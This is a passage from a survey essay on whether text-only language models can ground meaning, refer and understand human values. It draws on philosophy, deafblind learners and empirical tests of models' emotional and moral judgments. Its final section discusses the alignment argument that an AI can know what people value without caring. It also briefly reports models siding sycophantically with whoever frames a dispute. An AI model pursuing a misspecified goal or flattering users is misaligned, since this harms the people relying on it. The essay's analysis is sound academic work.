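Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from assertions in principle. They gave it more help than any real text would. The learner can choose two expressions and a context and ask an oracle, an imaginary source that is never wrong, whether the two have the same value there. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in context κ, then:

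answer(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The learner never sees the values. After a finite number of queries to the oracle, it must turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which has no access to the oracle, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context. Merrill and colleagues say that the learner can emulate a class of languages if the second program is always right for every language in the class.

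They proved that this is possible for every language that is "strongly transparent", which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is an example, and the method goes like this:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest: "1", "2", "3", "4" and so on.
2. Take "2+2" and ask whether it equals "1", then "2", then "3", then "4". The answer is yes at the fourth string, so 4 becomes the representation of "2+2".
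3. Do the same with "1+3", which also gets 4.
4. Treat two expressions as equal if they have the same representation.

The search always ends, because the list eventually reaches the expression itself.

The learner knows that "2+2" and "1+3" match, but not that they have anything to do with counting. If the values were voltages instead of numbers, and the same expressions matched, every answer would be the same. Merrill and colleagues' theorem is about which expressions are equivalent, and they accept that if meaning is picking out things in the world, a system without grounding can't have it.

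Most languages are not transparent. In a program, x can be 3 on one line and 7 on another, and "she" can refer to different people in different conversations. Emulation is impossible for some non-transparent languages. Merrill and colleagues built a family of tiny programming languages with a symbol M, whose secret value is either a whole number or infinity. Each program contains a number n and a function, leq(), that is true if n is less than M. The learner has to represent leq() well enough to tell which programs make it true.

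Suppose that M is infinite, and the learner asks about programs where n is 5, 40 and 100:

| n | Is leq() true if M is infinite? | Is leq() true if M is 101? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (asked) | Yes | Yes |
| 40 (asked) | Yes | Yes |
| 100 (asked) | Yes | Yes |
| 101 (not asked) | Yes | No |

The learner gets the same answers in both languages, so it forms the same representations for both. The languages differ from 101 onwards, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because M could always be one more than the largest number asked about. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key because anyone who knows it can run every program, but no finite set of assertions reveals it.

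The proof assumes that n has no upper limit and that the learner may make no mistakes. If n can't go above a million, the learner can find out all it needs to know about M with about twenty questions, by halving the range each time. Sight or touch also wouldn't help someone who could observe only a finite number of these comparisons, unless she could perceive M itself. The theorem is therefore at least as much about the limits of finite evidence as about missing senses.

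A real body of text also breaks several of the assumptions. Some of the differences make learning harder:

- A model in its first stage of training can't ask questions. It gets whatever assertions people happened to write, and some of them are false.
- The value of an expression in the theorem depends only on the words around it. What "that dog" refers to may depend on which dog is in front of the speaker.
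- Many authors write the text, and they disagree.

Merrill and colleagues show that disagreement between writers can be a worse problem than a shortage of data. Suppose two towns have two writers each. In the first, both writers think the baker's and the butcher's are closed. In the second, one writer thinks both are closed and the other thinks only the butcher's is open. A sentence counts as true in a town's writings if at least one writer believes it, and two sentences count as equivalent if at least one writer gives them the same truth value. "The baker's is open" and "the butcher's is open" are then equivalent in both towns, but neither is true in the first town and only the one about the butcher's is true in the second. Even an unlimited supply of assertions about which sentences are equivalent would not distinguish the two towns.

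Other differences make learning easier. Text contains explanations, questions and stories as well as assertions, and people count as understanding a language even though they make mistakes in it. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but expect English to be harder than code. English may be harder to emulate perfectly, but no human speaker does that either. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that the assertions in a text must be enough to teach its meaning, but it is weak evidence that a model can't learn English about as well as people know it.

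### Reference through history and community

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends much less on what its user knows than people had assumed. Someone who knows only that Aristotle was "some Greek philosopher" can still ask when he died, and her question is about Aristotle. The name reached her through a chain of speakers, just as Obama's name reaches people who read about him in newspapers.

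Putnam gives the example that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If someone who can't points at an elm and says "that's a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. She is deferring to people who can tell the trees apart.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke got it from a very short article, which is all he knows about Peano. Gödel actually found the proof, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's one belief about Peano describes Gödel, so that belief can't be what connects the name to Peano. But Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name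 goes back to Peano.

A model trained on the same article might produce the same sentence. Bender and Koller would say that the model had access only to form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have a history of using the words in its training text to refer, and that this history can connect the words to things even if the model has no access to it. Luke has no access to that history either, and he has never seen or touched Peano. Sensory contact therefore can't be a general requirement for reference, and claim 3 is false for people. Whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen think the way chatbots converse is some evidence that models do belong, but leave the question open.

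Mandelkern and Linzen's closing example is closer to the deafblind cases. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. Somehow he learns to use it well enough to write "Get me out of here!" and to mention Peano. They expect most people to agree that he refers to Peano. That seems right, but the story stipulates that Izzy learns the language, which Bender and Koller doubt is possible from text alone. He also has a human brain and plainly wants to get out, so people may assume that he has intentions like theirs and credit him with reference for that reason.

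Keller's colour words are an easier case. On this account, "scarlet" referred to scarlet when she wrote it, regardless of how well she could imagine the colour. She knew that other people could see colours and took her descriptions from them, so she was clearly deferring to them.

Bender and Koller have a good defence. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that their own argument is about whether a model's words refer to things, while Bender and Koller's main argument is about whether a model can learn the relation between words and things. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, but Luke hasn't learned who Peano was. Bender and Koller could therefore accept that the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts and still say that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so claim 2 could hold even if claim 3 is false. But Luke and the person who confuses elms with beeches also know very little about what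 they are referring to, and most people would say that they understand these words slightly rather than not at all. Anyone who denies that the octopus understands "coconut" even slightly needs a reason other than its ignorance.

### Whether a model can intend to defer

Kripke thought that a person who hears a name borrows its reference only if she intends to use it as the speaker she heard it from did. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be using it to refer to the emperor. Ants have no intention of preserving a name's reference, and perhaps language models don't either.

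Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding. Small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or communities of speakers, so an implicit intention to use words as others do must be enough. They don't claim that models have this intention, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit, but they think it plays a larger role. They imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can easily see what the object is, so they assume she means the sports equipment. If she did, her statement would be true. Yet most people would judge it false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" means here. English can't determine it, because it allows both meanings.

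They give several reasons why a model can't have even implicit intentions of this kind. The software that splits text into tokens discards information about which strings are meaningful words. The model gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. And since a network of the same design could process proteins or brain scans, it has no information indicating that its vectors stand for language.

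The argument about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, the model then computes new vectors that depend on the context, so "bat" gets different vectors in sentences about caves and baseball. This doesn't show that the model intends anything, but it removes one reason for saying it can't. The argument about proteins would apply equally to Keller, whose nerve signals didn't come labelled as words or as water, yet she learned to tell which were which.

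Some philosophers think that models can refer without any intention to defer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Koch's argument that at least the proper names in a model's text can inherit their reference from the training data. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system's word refers to the main source of the information associated with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training information about a "Muhammad" came from a famous boxer, a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a problem for a theory based only on training, but a theory that also included the current conversation, in which the customer gave his name, could avoid it.

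Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopies, because a photocopier preserves what it is given, but they doubt that a model preserves meaning. If a community's language had the word patterns of English but completely different meanings, a model trained on its text would learn exactly what it learns from English text, so its training seems to depend on the patterns and not on the meanings.

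Externalists, who hold that reference depends on things outside the speaker's head, would expect such a result. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth had the same beliefs about "water", but each was referring to the liquid on her own planet. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why two language models that are identical after training couldn't also mean different things by the same word, if models can refer at all.

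The need for an intention is therefore a stronger objection than the lack of senses, and nobody has settled it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's sentences have only what they call "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it. Even then, people could learn from a chatbot that bats can fly, just as they could from sufficiently reliable marks in the sand.

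### What makes a vector about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a model's internal states instead of its words. They ask what would make a vector inside the model be about dogs or uranium. Drawing on mainstream theories of how states of the brain represent things, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through a causal connection that may be long and indirect.
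2. Evolution, learning or training has favoured the state because it carries that information.

Smoke meets the first condition, because it carries information about fire, but not the second. Certain neurons in the visual cortex meet both, because they respond to edges and evolution favoured them for doing so. The second condition also explains how a representation can be wrong. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it has failed to do what evolution selected it to do, whereas smoke without a fire hasn't failed at anything.

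They argue that a text-only model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have told them. A model relies on other people's contact with the world in the same way, but unlike any human, it does so for everything.

For the second condition, they rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters favour true answers, training preserves internal states that carry information about the facts, because those states help the model get the facts right. They also argue, more tentatively, that training a model to predict text may sometimes be enough. Researchers have trained models only to predict legal moves in a board game and found that the models encode the positions on the board. These encodings affect which moves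 the models predict, and training presumably preserved them because they improved the predictions.

One weakness of the argument from ratings is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training will favour any mistake they share. Most of what raters believe about ordinary matters is true, which limits this problem, but it is still hard to tell whether training has selected a state for tracking the facts or for tracking what raters approve of. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states might track features of the world that matter for its reward but don't match any human concept. Such a state could be about something in the world other than what people mean by the corresponding word.

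On this account, referential grounding does not require images or a body, because a text-only model can meet both conditions for it. Images and a body are also not enough, since a model trained on pictures might represent only patterns of pixels. Similarly, a language model gains no grounding from sending instructions to a robot if a separate program moves the robot and the language model never learns from the results.

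Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. If engineers trained a model to predict what comes next in recordings from millions of people, its word "football" would have as much sensorimotor grounding as a word could have. But the model would have learned only to continue recordings of other people's contact with the world, much as a text-only model continues their writing.

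The example shows that sensorimotor and referential grounding differ, but sensory data may still contribute to reference. If predicting moves can produce states about a game board, predicting the recordings could presumably produce states about footballs. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. In 2026 they added that the training of some newer robot models links perception, action and success. Some of those models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully, which meets the second condition more directly than ratings of text do.

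Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. One reader replied that a thermometer also correlates with temperature and understands nothing, which is true but doesn't contradict their account. If the account is right, it refutes claim 3 for the models it covers but doesn't affect claim 1.

### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers mainly disputes claim 1, that nothing without senses can understand. He argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. He acknowledges that Keller was not a pure thinker, so he has to argue from imagined cases.

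The oldest thought experiment about thinking without perception is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence fully grown, suspended in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would know that he existed without knowing that he had a body. But the man could still see and feel if someone uncovered his eyes or moved his arms. Chalmers therefore imagines a thinker with no senses at all, an AI system without inputs that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

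His argument is that such a system is conceivable, and that what is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He then looks for such a reason:

- All concepts might consist partly of sensory experience. He finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two".
- All thoughts might depend on links to the thinker's surroundings. Twin Earth makes this plausible for thoughts about water, but not for the thought that two plus two is four.
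- Scientists might discover that all human thinking relies on some process that needs the senses, and conclude that a system without it doesn't really think. Chalmers doubts that they will. He adds that a system that met every other test for thinking would be on a par with a thinker anyway.

This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that something is possible just because people can conceive of it. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that a pure thinker could exist, not that one could learn to think, from text or in any other way. But it puts the burden on defenders of claim 1 to explain what the senses contribute to a thought about prime numbers.

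A pure thinker could think about numbers, about itself, and about whether something causes its thoughts, but not about Barack Obama or water, because nothing would connect it to them. Chalmers therefore also considers a pure thinker that can receive and produce language, which is the better comparison for a text-only model. Other speakers would connect this thinker to Obama and water.

If a text-only model has concepts at all, it would still only partly grasp sensory ones such as red, painful and loud, like Mary in her black-and-white room. Chalmers says the same of walking and dancing, and thinks it is arguably true of spatial concepts. Keller had far fewer gaps than a model with no first-hand experience of any of these, because she had felt pain, had walked and knew the shapes of things by touch. The words she understood only in part were mainly those for colour and sound.

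### What is left of the four claims

| Claim | What survives | On whose premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing without senses can understand | Little, unless someone shows that all thought depends on sensing | Chalmers's, that what is conceivable is possible unless there is a reason against it |
| 2. Meaning cannot be learned from text alone | The claim that text doesn't teach a learner to pick out things or speakers' intentions. A learner can recover which expressions are equivalent in some formal languages, but provably not in others | Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, and Merrill and colleagues' perfect standard |
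| 3. Words without sensory contact do not refer | Nothing for people. For models, the claim that their words don't refer because they can't intend to defer, which is no longer about the senses | Kripke's and Putnam's for people, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's for models |
| 4. Without the relevant sense, one understands words for sensory things only in part | All of it, and for a text-only model it covers pain and bodily action as well as colour | Chalmers's, that full possession of a sensory concept takes experience |

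Harnad would keep a stronger version of claim 2, since he holds that a learner needs some directly grounded words before any others can mean anything to it. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument doesn't refute him, because Luke had many directly grounded words before he read about Peano. No human case can show whether deference works for a speaker who has no directly grounded words.

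## What is needed to understand words for human values

Understanding words such as "cruel", "fair" and "dignity" involves both things people can explain and things they mostly feel. Someone who fully understands "cruel" recognises ordinary cases, such as kicking a dog. She can say why that is cruel and why a dentist who hurts a patient usually isn't, and she knows how cruelty differs from strictness. She also has some idea of what the dog feels, and would normally want the kicking to stop. A learner could have some parts of this understanding without the others, and the research on colour is more informative about some parts than others.

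| Part of a value word | Example | Nearest thing in the research on colour | What it suggests about learning from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | Kicking a dog is cruel | Knowing that bananas are yellow | Confidence where people describe the case, doubt where they take it for granted |
| Reasons and exceptions | Giving a sick child a larger share can be fair | Explaining why stop signs are red, and judging invented objects | Confidence |
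| Links to other values | Dignity is closer to respect than to comfort | Knowing that red is nearer orange than green | Confidence |
| Felt quality | The shame of losing one's dignity in public | What red looks like | Doubt |
| Pull to act | Wanting to stop someone from being cruel | None | Nothing either way |

Text should teach the reasons behind value words, and the links between them, even better than it teaches the equivalent facts about colour. People seldom explain why bananas are yellow, but they argue about fairness in court judgments, advice columns and novels. A sighted child can also check colour words by looking, which a blind child can't do. No child can check "fair" with any of the senses, so every child has to learn much of its meaning from what people say.

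It is less certain that a language model can learn about typical cases from text, because writers may leave them out. People mention an elephant's colour mainly when it is white, and they may mention ordinary decency just as rarely. Newspapers report cruelty to dogs, but hardly anyone writes that waking a child for school isn't cruel. A large model's training text probably fills most of these gaps, as GPT-4's did for the colours of animals, but it can't cover situations that nobody has described.

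Chalmers's point about Mary and the felt quality of "red" also applies to "painful". The models in Xu's study rated the pleasantness of words close to the human average, but a model can rate "funeral" as unpleasant without knowing what grief is like. We can't learn about the pull to act from colour, because knowing that something is yellow doesn't normally make anyone want to act.

### How Keller learned "think" and "love"

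Anne Sullivan could not teach Helen Keller the word "love" by putting an object in her hand, as she could with "mug". In Chapter VI of her autobiography, Keller recalls bringing Sullivan some early violets. Sullivan put an arm round her and spelled "I love Helen", and Keller asked what love was. Sullivan pointed to Keller's heart, which puzzled her. Keller asked whether love was the sweetness of the flowers, then whether it was the warmth of the sun. Sullivan said no both times. These guesses resemble Keller's earlier confusion of "mug" and "milk". The flowers and the sunshine were both present when Sullivan used the word, and both were pleasant.

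A day or two later Keller was threading beads in a pattern of two large and three small, and making many mistakes. She noticed one and stopped to work out how the beads should go. Sullivan touched her forehead and spelled "think". Keller writes that she knew at once that this was the name of what was going on in her head. Sullivan could tell from the beads and the pause that Keller was thinking, so she could spell the word while it was happening, as she had spelled "water" while the water ran.

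Keller then returned to the word "love" and asked whether it meant the sun that had just come out. Sullivan compared love to the clouds, explaining that nobody can touch a cloud, but people feel the rain and know how glad the flowers are to have it. She added that without love Keller would not be happy or want to play.

Keller therefore learned "think" by direct grounding, in Harnad's sense, except that the word was linked to one of her own mental states rather than to an object. She learned "love" partly from an explanation in words. A model can now train on that explanation, but it helped Keller because she already knew rain, play and her mother's kisses. The ordinary training of a text-only model includes nothing like the lesson with the beads, because even if the model has internal states that resemble thinking, nobody names them as they occur.

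Keller wrote this account about fifteen years later, and her sudden understanding is as suspiciously neat as the usual story of the pump. Her wrong guesses are easier to believe because Sullivan recorded similar mistakes at the time.

### Bridgman's questions about God

Samuel Gridley Howe, a Unitarian, believed that children are born with a conscience and a readiness to believe in God, and that doctrines taught too early would be mere words to them. He told Laura Bridgman's teachers to leave religious questions to him.

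Bridgman cared about who got what, regardless of what anyone had taught her about fairness. Howe reports that she liked the teachers to make a fuss of other children, but became jealous if they overdid it and wanted rather more than her share. She also made less able pupils wait on her in ways she knew the others would not accept. She could therefore connect the word "fair" to her own wants and grievances, and she could already predict what other people would put up with.

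In 1843 Howe married and went to Europe for more than a year. Bridgman was thirteen and full of questions about God and death, and while he was away other people taught her the orthodox Christian doctrines he had tried to keep from her. She wrote to ask Howe what she should say to God when she had done wrong, and why God did not love people who did wrong if they loved him. Howe came home convinced that others had spoiled his experiment. Bridgman joined a Baptist church as an adult.

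The experiment could never have shown that religious ideas are inborn, since Bridgman had always lived among religious people. But her question about God's love suggests that she understood much of what they told her. She applied an idea of fairness, that love deserves love in return, to someone she knew only from words, and noticed that the doctrine seemed to conflict with it.

Her later religious writing is harder to judge, because so much of it follows the Bible. In a poem about heaven, though, she called it "summerly" and life on earth "wintery". She had felt warmth and cold herself, and she used them much as Keller did in guessing that love was the sun.

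### People who have never felt pain

Keller and Bridgman were deafblind but could feel pain and affection. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt normal physical pain, though they can see and hear. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested how twelve of them judged other people's pain. According to Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), these patients did not grimace or pull away when examiners pricked them, pinched them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius to their skin.

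The patients and a comparison group rated the pain of described situations, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, from 1 to 10. The two groups' ratings of other people's pain did not differ. The patients also judged pain from facial expressions much as the comparison group did. But when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted to the pain, their ratings were significantly lower and varied more. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch than the comparison group did.

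The patients did well on the descriptions, which are the closest of the three to what a text-only model receives. This is probably because people talk a lot about dentists and mosquitoes, so the patients had heard how bad each one is. Hardly anyone discusses how much it hurts to fall from a gymnastics bar, and the patients couldn't draw on memories of their own falls as other viewers could. The study doesn't prove this explanation, because the clips differed from the questionnaire in form as well as in familiarity. With only twelve patients, it could also have missed a moderate difference where it found none.

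Pain ratings were strongly related to how readily a person shares other people's emotions among the patients, but not in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who have never felt pain can still recognise it in others and feel for them, but may greatly underestimate it without emotional cues, unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

A brain-imaging study that Danziger published with two colleagues in 2009 fits this conclusion. The British Psychological Society reports that higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions people use to take someone else's perspective, but only in the patients. The patients also showed activity in regions that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that these regions may respond to anything striking, so their activity doesn't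 show that the patients were simulating pain.

The patients could presumably draw on other bad feelings, such as fear and sadness, when they imagined someone's pain. Nobody has shown that a text-only model has any feelings to draw on.

### What models know about feelings

Many of the models in recent tests were trained on images as well as text, so their scores don't measure what a model can learn from text alone. But images don't contain the feeling of pain or shame any more than text does, and the questions in these tests were in words.

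*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six models five published tests. One question describes a man whose unpleasant supervisor leaves, and asks whether he will most likely feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Another asks what to do when a colleague who has lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the tests' original studies. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new tests that people found about as difficult as the old ones.

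This is good evidence that models know how emotions relate to their causes, which is like knowing how colours relate to each other on the colour wheel. It doesn't show that they understand feelings better than people do. The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, so the tests favour anyone who has absorbed a lot of psychology, and most of the human scores came from university students, staff or paid online workers.

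Models do worse when a character hides an emotion. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 items in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified 60 per cent of openly expressed emotions but 32 per cent of hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38 per cent of the hidden ones. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models described the colleague as feeling wronged, but the answer key gave dislike or dissatisfaction. People might well disagree about the colleague's emotion too.

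Recognising a feeling also didn't guarantee a good reply. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages, but ranked last of the nine models in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. It tended to offer brief sympathy and then a list of solutions.

### "Shame him" and "shave him"

In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 described actions correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that models did well mainly because the wording was familiar. They reworded 30 of the descriptions, changing a few words or even one letter so that the meaning changed a lot. In the United States, 374 people rated either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The instructions stated that strange wording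 was not a mistake.

| Action | Average human rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
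| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original wording, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. The ratings from Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, changed by 1.25 points.

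Missing experience doesn't explain these errors, because someone who has never felt shame can still know that a shave isn't a humiliation. The models seem to have responded to the familiar sentence instead of the one they were given, which is closer to the "Frost King" affair than to Keller's ignorance of colour. These models are also old or small, and current ones may well miss fewer such changes.

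Newer models have done well on a different test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five models judged ten pairs of descriptions that differed in wording but not in meaning, and each model gave both descriptions the same yes-or-no verdict in nine or ten of the pairs. They might still fail Schröder's test, because a model that overlooks small changes would also keep its verdict when the meaning stays the same. Answers also vary more on a finer scale. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which included GPT-5.4, models kept the same usual position across three wordings in only 50 to 75 per cent of dilemmas, though they ranked the dilemmas in much the same order.

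Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used real disputes rather than test items. They asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Changing a trivial detail altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when a model answered again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3 per cent. The form of the question mattered at least as much. Asking for an explanation before the verdict altered 22.8 per cent, and letting the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list altered 55 per cent.

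In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for a cup of caffeinated tea. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three blamed him instead.

Many of these changes come from cases with no settled answer. When the researchers altered the story, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 per cent of the time, but verdicts against the other person changed only 8.9 per cent of the time. Madur's five models agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios and did little better than chance on the other 21, most of which moral philosophers also dispute. People judging the tea-maker might also waver.

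A model that gives more consistent moral verdicts doesn't necessarily give better ones. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue moral cases decisively. After the training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6 per cent of its verdicts, down from 14.3 per cent. But the model accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often than before, and in 44 per cent of disputes it still sided with whichever party told the story, switching sides when the other party told it.

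### How much it hurts, and for whom

The errors that do look like missing experience concern how strong a feeling is and whose it is. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) hid the emotion words in more than 33,000 Reddit posts about the writers' own feelings and had 14 models fill them in. GPT-4o chose the exact word 31 per cent of the time. The larger models often chose a milder word than the writer had, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". A learner who knew which feeling fits a situation but not how strong it gets would make this kind of mistake.

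Other results from the same study make that explanation less certain. The models also tended to use "grateful" where the writer had used "thankful", and Shu and colleagues consider gratitude the deeper feeling. Three emotion experts compared GPT-4o's word with the writer's in 213 posts where the two differed, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. But the experts hadn't felt what the writers felt either, so they could judge only which word sounded more plausible.

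Writing may be a poor record of how much something hurts. In *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, four models read short texts by people with chronic pain and scored catastrophizing, a tendency to dwell on pain and expect the worst. Their scores agreed strongly with those of human raters, but no model's scores were significantly related to the pain intensity patients reported. Nobody had asked the models to estimate intensity, so this is only a hint. But if writing is a poor record of pain, a human reader with plenty of experience of pain would also have trouble judging its intensity from text.

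Gratitude is a better test of whether a model can judge an event from a particular person's point of view. For *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 stories about everyday favours, such as sharing an umbrella in a downpour. Forty-eight Chinese students read them as either the helper or the person helped, and rated them on a five-point scale. Twelve models rated both versions.

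The models' ratings reflected how badly someone needed help. The gap between urgent and unneeded help was 1.33 points for the students and between 1.16 and 1.83 for the models. But the students also rated the recipient's gratitude 0.76 points higher when they read the story as the recipient. This second gap was smaller in all 12 models, ranging from 0.05 to 0.73 points, and in 11 of them the shortfall was too large to put down to chance. Telling the models that they were Chinese students reduced the shortfall by less than a quarter on average.

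Chen and colleagues suggest that models fall short because a text usually records a favour from one side only, so the difference between the two sides leaves little trace in writing. Models may also fall short because they have never needed a favour themselves, but this can't be a complete barrier. The best model, Doubao-2.1-Pro, presumably lacks that experience too, yet it came within 0.03 points of the students on gratitude, which gives Chen and colleagues' explanation some support.

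Language models may also miss some violations of dignity because people rarely spell them out in text. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all correctly explained what dignity is and why Kant thought that using a person as a means violates it. The researchers then asked how often two servants should take turns holding up the missing corner of a family's picnic canopy. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed schedules, and neither pointed out that a person was doing the job of a pole. Philosophers have written at length about dignity, but few people have needed to write that a servant shouldn't be used this way. The question does invite a schedule, though, and some people would probably have given one.

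A model's apparent understanding of a value is most likely to be real when people have argued about the value at length and the question is how one consideration affects another, such as whether it is fair to give a sick child a larger share. Wrong answers to such questions are more likely to come from misreading or the form of the question than from the model's lack of feeling. The model is likely to understand less when it has to judge how much an unusual injury or humiliation hurts in a story where nobody reacts, or when the right answer depends on something too obvious for people to write down.

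## Why understanding human values is not the same as acting on them

A model that can explain why a sick child might fairly get a larger share has some value knowledge, meaning it can say what people value. Value motivation is being moved to act on that knowledge. A model could have value motivation without feelings, if something in the model reliably steered its actions towards what people value. Researchers were arguing about whether motivation would come with knowledge long before any program could discuss fairness.

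### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a machine called the Outcome Pump that makes whatever future its user describes more likely. A user whose mother is in a burning building asks for her to be further from the building's centre, and the machine can grant this by throwing her out. The machine also has a Regret Button and avoids futures in which the user presses it, but a future in which a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button also meets that requirement.

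The Outcome Pump has no idea what anyone means. A superintelligent AI would know, and some critics concluded that it could not make such a mistake, because an AI too stupid to understand "save my mother" would be too stupid to be dangerous. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered in 2013 that the genie knows but doesn't care. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A very intelligent AI will work out what its designers meant, because their wishes are facts about the world and it is good at learning facts.
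2. What it does with those facts depends on the objective its designers gave it earlier, when it was simpler and they understood human values imperfectly.
3. If that objective differs from what they wanted, learning what they wanted gives the AI no reason to change it.

Telling the AI to do what people mean doesn't avoid the problem, because the designers would have to build that instruction into the early system correctly too, before there is a finished system that could tell them how. MIRI's researchers compared the AI to people who learn that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but who keep using contraception anyway.

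The argument gives good reason to think that a system can understand human values without being motivated to act on them, but not that this usually happens. Its second step also describes a system that gets its objective before it understands much. A language model first learns from text what people value, and training on people's preferences then shapes how it acts.

### What Barnett and his critics each concede

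Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He agreed with them that an AI could understand human values without caring about them. But he thought they had also expected trouble producing an explicit function that people could consult to find out how good an outcome is. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or say nothing, but GPT-4 gives its judgments when asked, and Barnett thought they were approaching an average person's in quality. He found several passages in which they had expected this to be hard. Nate Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

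A year later, Barnett admitted that he had worded the post carelessly and restated his main point as one about how AI systems behave. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected an AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

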